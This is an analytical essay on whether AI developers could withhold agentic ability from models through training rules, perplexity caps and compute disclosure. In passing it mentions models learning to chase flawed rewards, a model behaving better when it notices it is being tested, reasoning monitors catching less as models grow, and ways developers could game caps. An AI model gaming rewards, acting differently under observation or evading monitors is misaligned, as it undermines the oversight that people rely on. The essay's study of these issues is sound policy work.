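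One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents need not compete. Most of a system's intelligence may come from a large model trained to predict fixed data, and the agent can be a fairly thin layer that uses it. Kimi-Dev gives this some support, since most of its final version's advantage as an agent was already present at the first repair. But the fixed data is mostly text by people, who have goals and write plans, so a model that learns to predict it also learns a good deal about acting. People also began connecting language models to command lines soon after getting access to the models. LawZero accepts that predicting human text teaches a model about acting, which is why it objects to imitating people as well as to rewarding outcomes.

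*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises doubts about whether the method will work and whether success would be safe, because a successful Scientist AI could have the same alignment failures as an agent. This might happen through the way people use it. Suppose a programmer asks the predictor which edit is most likely to fix the exports, applies it, reports the test results and asks again. Together, the programmer and the predictor do what an agent does, and a short script could replace the programmer.

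Gwern argues that tools are worse than agents, but a tool can be worse than an agent and still be very good, so the argument does not rule out a reasoning-only model. The original SWE-RL experiment made a model better at repairing software and slightly better at mathematics without letting it act. If Gwern is right, a reasoning-only model will be less capable and sell less well than an agent, and its developer or customers will be tempted to add the missing agency later. How much ability and sales the developer would lose, and how easily the agency could be added, depends on where the developer draws the line between reasoning and agency.

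### Four places to draw the line

A developer could exclude repository tasks, allow only single-turn edits, cap the number of turns, or train without restriction and limit what the finished model can do.

| Rule | What the developer could do with the ferry bug |
|---|---|
| No repository tasks | Nothing; the model practises on mathematics and self-contained programming problems |
| Single-turn edits only | Put the complaint and the files in a prompt, and score one answer |
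| Cap of 50 turns | Let the model search, edit and run tests, but score whatever exists after turn 50 |
| Limits in deployment only | Train in a full sandbox, then release the model without a command line or with short sessions |

Excluding repository tasks from training would probably do little harm to general reasoning, since Nvidia's single-turn repository stage improved only software repair in models that already reasoned well. The loss of software skill would hinder safety research, because much of that research consists of writing and repairing code, for example to run evaluations or train a monitor.

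The rule would also miss some training that improves repository skills. Surge AI's model got better at repository tasks after practising office work, which a ban on code would have allowed. (The model had also imitated another agent, which a rule about RL would not cover either.) Widening the ban to every task in which a model acts over many turns would close this gap, but then it would no longer be a rule about repositories. "Repository" is also hard to define. Hybrid-Gym put competition problems inside dummy repositories, and a developer could just as easily paste a small repository into one long file and call it a programming problem.

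Allowing only single-turn edits would keep the kind of training that produced the gains in SWE-RL and in Kimi-Dev's final stage. The model could still learn to diagnose a fault, write a repair and write a test for it. It would get no practice at recovering from mistakes, which Zhu and colleagues found to be the main benefit of multi-turn RL.

Safety researchers could use such a model, but they would have to run its code themselves. An experiment with 40 rounds of running code and reporting back, at three minutes each, would take two hours of a researcher's attention. Researchers would soon write a harness, which is software that does this for them.

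A developer could also reintroduce agency during training. For example, it could put the first 30 turns of a finished trajectory into a prompt, ask the model for the next action, and have a second model score the answer. This task is single-turn by definition, because the model responds once to a fixed prompt, but it teaches the model how to continue a long job. A rule to prevent this would have to specify what a prompt may contain, and in particular whether it may include a record of earlier actions.

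**A cap on turns** gives up less. Successful attempts at Surge AI's office tasks typically took 30 to 40 turns, so a limit of 50 would allow most of them. The original Kimi model's median attempt on DeepSWE took 150 steps, so the same limit would cut most of those short. Safety researchers would still have an assistant that could run a small experiment from start to finish.

A cap on turns is a poor way to limit agency, because one turn can contain a script that searches the project, applies a repair, runs the tests and tries another repair if they fail. RL under such a cap would reward a model for packing more into each turn, so it might teach the model to write these scripts. The developer could also limit commands, tokens and running time. It would also need to stop work from carrying over between attempts, since ten 20-turn attempts that share a file of notes amount to one 200-turn job.

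A cap on turns restricts models less as they improve. Surge AI's training shortened the median DeepSWE attempt by about a third, so the same number of turns covered more work. Limiting turns during training also does not limit a model's later ability to use them. The final version of Kimi-Dev, whose RL was entirely single-turn, kept improving past 70 turns once it had become an agent.

**Restricting only deployment** would not reduce the model's reasoning ability, and the developer could adjust the limits after an incident or make exceptions for safety researchers. It is the most practical of the four options if the main worry is what customers might do with an agent. It does almost nothing to address LawZero's worry about goals that form in training, because it takes effect only after training. It also doesn't cover what a model does before release, such as o1's behavior in its test environment.

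Even if a developer withheld agency, it would still be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who stole or bought the weights could use it. A customer with ordinary access might not need the weights, since software can run the model's answers and feed them back to it with the results. That software would not have to be sophisticated, because METR found no significant difference between Anthropic's own harness and a simple loop of acting and reading.

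Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reports that in November 2026 the strongest model Anthropic used internally scored 186.3 on the company's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its strongest released model scored 179.4. A deployment rule that covered only customers would not apply to the stronger model.

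### What it would take to restore agency

Kimi-Dev is the natural test case for any rule that withholds agency in training. Its workflow-trained version matched the base model's best agent score after about 100 example trajectories. This suggests that someone else could quickly undo a company's months of work to withhold agency.

The result probably makes restoring agency look too easy, because Kimi-Dev had already trained on billions of tokens of simulated agent sessions. A developer serious about withholding agency would leave those sessions out. No one has published the same test on a model trained without them.

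The length of the tasks matters more. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of short repairs, while the agency that worries people is the ability to pursue something for days. Suppose that 100 trajectories restored a 50% time horizon of one hour. A task that takes a skilled person three working days, or 24 hours, is about 4.6 doublings longer. With METR's slope of 0.6, the chance of success would be

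1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × 4.6)) ≈ 6%

If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, the chance of success would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. These figures are so far apart that a result on short repairs is very weak evidence of what would happen on long projects.

Long tasks are also harder to teach. An attempt may run for many hours, and RL gives little signal until the model sometimes succeeds. Imitation avoids that problem but needs a teacher that can already do the task. Yang and colleagues got their trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another company's agent. If one developer withholds agency while its competitors sell agents that work for days, anyone with the first developer's weights can collect training examples from the competitors' agents. If all the leading developers withheld it, there would be no such teacher. Withholding agency could therefore be a fairly strong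 safeguard if the whole industry did it, even if it is weak when only one company does.

Surge AI's small RL run offers some evidence to the contrary, since it seemed to help on the many-hour tasks of SWE-Marathon, though the margin of error was wide. The model was also already an agent before the run, so the result is better evidence about extending agency than about restoring it.

A developer could directly measure how much training it takes to add agency to the withheld model. It would give a team the model and a series of training budgets, perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories and then increasing amounts of RL, and record the time horizon the team reached with each. If 1,000 trajectories produced an eight-hour horizon, the rule would achieve very little. If the team needed a large part of the training originally required for agency, the rule would be a real barrier.

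If agency were easy to restore, withholding it would create another problem, which people who study slowdowns call an overhang. If reasoning keeps improving while agency stays the same, the gap grows between what the model does and what it could do with a little more training. Ending or breaking the rule would then give the model several years' worth of agency within weeks. A developer would want to know the size of that gap before relying on the rule for long.

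### The perplexity debate

In late 2026, the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about how to measure and limit progress. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and stay below each limit until they understand and monitor their models better (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

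Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest ones. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7.

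A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the wider aim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Developers measure perplexity after pretraining and before RL, so a perplexity limit would restrict what a model learns from predicting text, including much of its reasoning, but allow any amount of agency training. A developer who wanted to advance reasoning and withhold agency would need to limit agency training and leave learning from text mostly unrestricted.

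The figures Anthropic assembled show how much RL can add. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table gives some of the numbers, as 机器之心 reports them, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
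| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Losses for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not comparable because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the perplexity of each token.

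Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from stages after pretraining, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from agency. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits the same shift to RL with improving both mathematics and software engineering by agents.

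Kaplan's strongest objection is that if developers agreed to cap pretraining, they would put more RL on smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move text prediction into the RL stage, where the cap would not apply. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains in thousands of RL environments, and a flawed reward in just one can teach a model to chase scores. Some recent incidents involved such environments.

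Kaplan also reports evidence that larger base models may be safer. Anthropic gave four models the same later training and scored their misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. The scores fell steadily as the size of the base model increased, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

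OpenAI's opposing concern, which Kaplan accepts, is that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning catch less. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve along with the models they watch, but nobody has shown that they will improve as fast.

The argument that a perplexity cap would push developers towards RL assumes that RL stays unrestricted. If a rule also restricted agency training, single-turn RL would be their main option. That might suit someone who wants better reasoning, though flawed rewards could still teach a model to pursue high scores within a single response.

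Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger set of rules. They think further RL on existing base models could plausibly produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also show that a developer could cheat by training a model never to write the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Counting turns has the same weakness, because a script can do fifty things in one turn.

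Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model. These include a general capability index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover the effects of RL. But a single index would rise just as much whether a developer improved only reasoning or only agency, so a rule that treats them differently would need a separate score for each.

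### What a developer would have to disclose

To check whether a developer was following a rule about agency, an outsider would need to know what the training consisted of. The total computing power used would be little help. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but according to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some of the most capable.

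Companies have begun to publish some of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) cites the report's figures for one week in July, when safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research and AI-driven research used about 12%. The categories are based on the purpose of the work, so single-turn and multi-turn RL could fall into the same one.

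In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed record. Each company would log the hours, type of work, model and data for every job on its chips, then publish totals that auditors could check. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

For a rule about agency, the log would need to record each RL run's tools, turns and trajectory length. Here is a hypothetical disclosure.

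| RL tasks | Tools | Median turns | Longest attempt | Median tokens | Share of RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | None | 1 | 1 turn | 20,000 | 40% |
| Repository edits from a prompt | None | 1 | 1 turn | 30,000 | 25% |
| Repositories in a sandbox | Command line, editor | 60 | 200 turns | 120,000 | 20% |
| Office work | Documents, calendar, web | 35 | 80 turns | 90,000 | 15% |

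A ban on repository tasks would rule out 45% of this training and would not affect the office work. If the ban allowed single-turn edits, it would rule out 20%. A ban on all multi-turn RL would rule out 35%, and a cap of 50 turns would cut short more than half of the sandbox attempts and some of the office ones. Without the breakdown, outsiders could not tell which of these rules the company was following.

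The developer would have to publish the distribution of turns per attempt, weighted by computing power as well as by number of attempts, because an average could obscure the long jobs. For example, 1,000 attempts averaging three turns could consist of 990 single-turn answers and ten attempts of 200 turns each, with the long attempts accounting for about two thirds of all turns.

A model can also acquire agency without RL. Kimi-Dev learned from simulated sessions in mid-training, and Nvidia's final model learned from an agentic teacher. So the developer would also have to disclose any trajectories used for pretraining or fine-tuning, and how any teacher model was trained. The developer should also state whether single-turn prompts contain records of earlier actions, how many commands fit into one turn, and whether anything carries over from one attempt to the next. The results of an attempt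 to restore agency would be more useful than most of these details, because they measure how well agency has been withheld.

Auditors could use sandbox records as at least one independent check on a company's claim to train on single-turn edits. Multi-turn software training keeps thousands of sandboxes running, whereas single-turn training needs a sandbox only while it runs the tests, or not at all if a judge model does the scoring. Renting ten thousand sandboxes around the clock would therefore cast doubt on the claim. Auditors would need more than a log of AI chips to see this, because the sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors.

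The harder obstacle is secrecy, since the mixture of RL tasks is one of the main things companies compete on. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic gave METR extensive access but then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

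A rule about agency could work similarly. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could inspect the full log and publish only whether the company had complied. The public would have to trust them, which is easier if the rule leaves them little to interpret. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible readings. Evaluators can count turns, tools and tokens from a log, but they would have no comparable way to tell whether a company had trained on a repository task to improve reasoning or agency.
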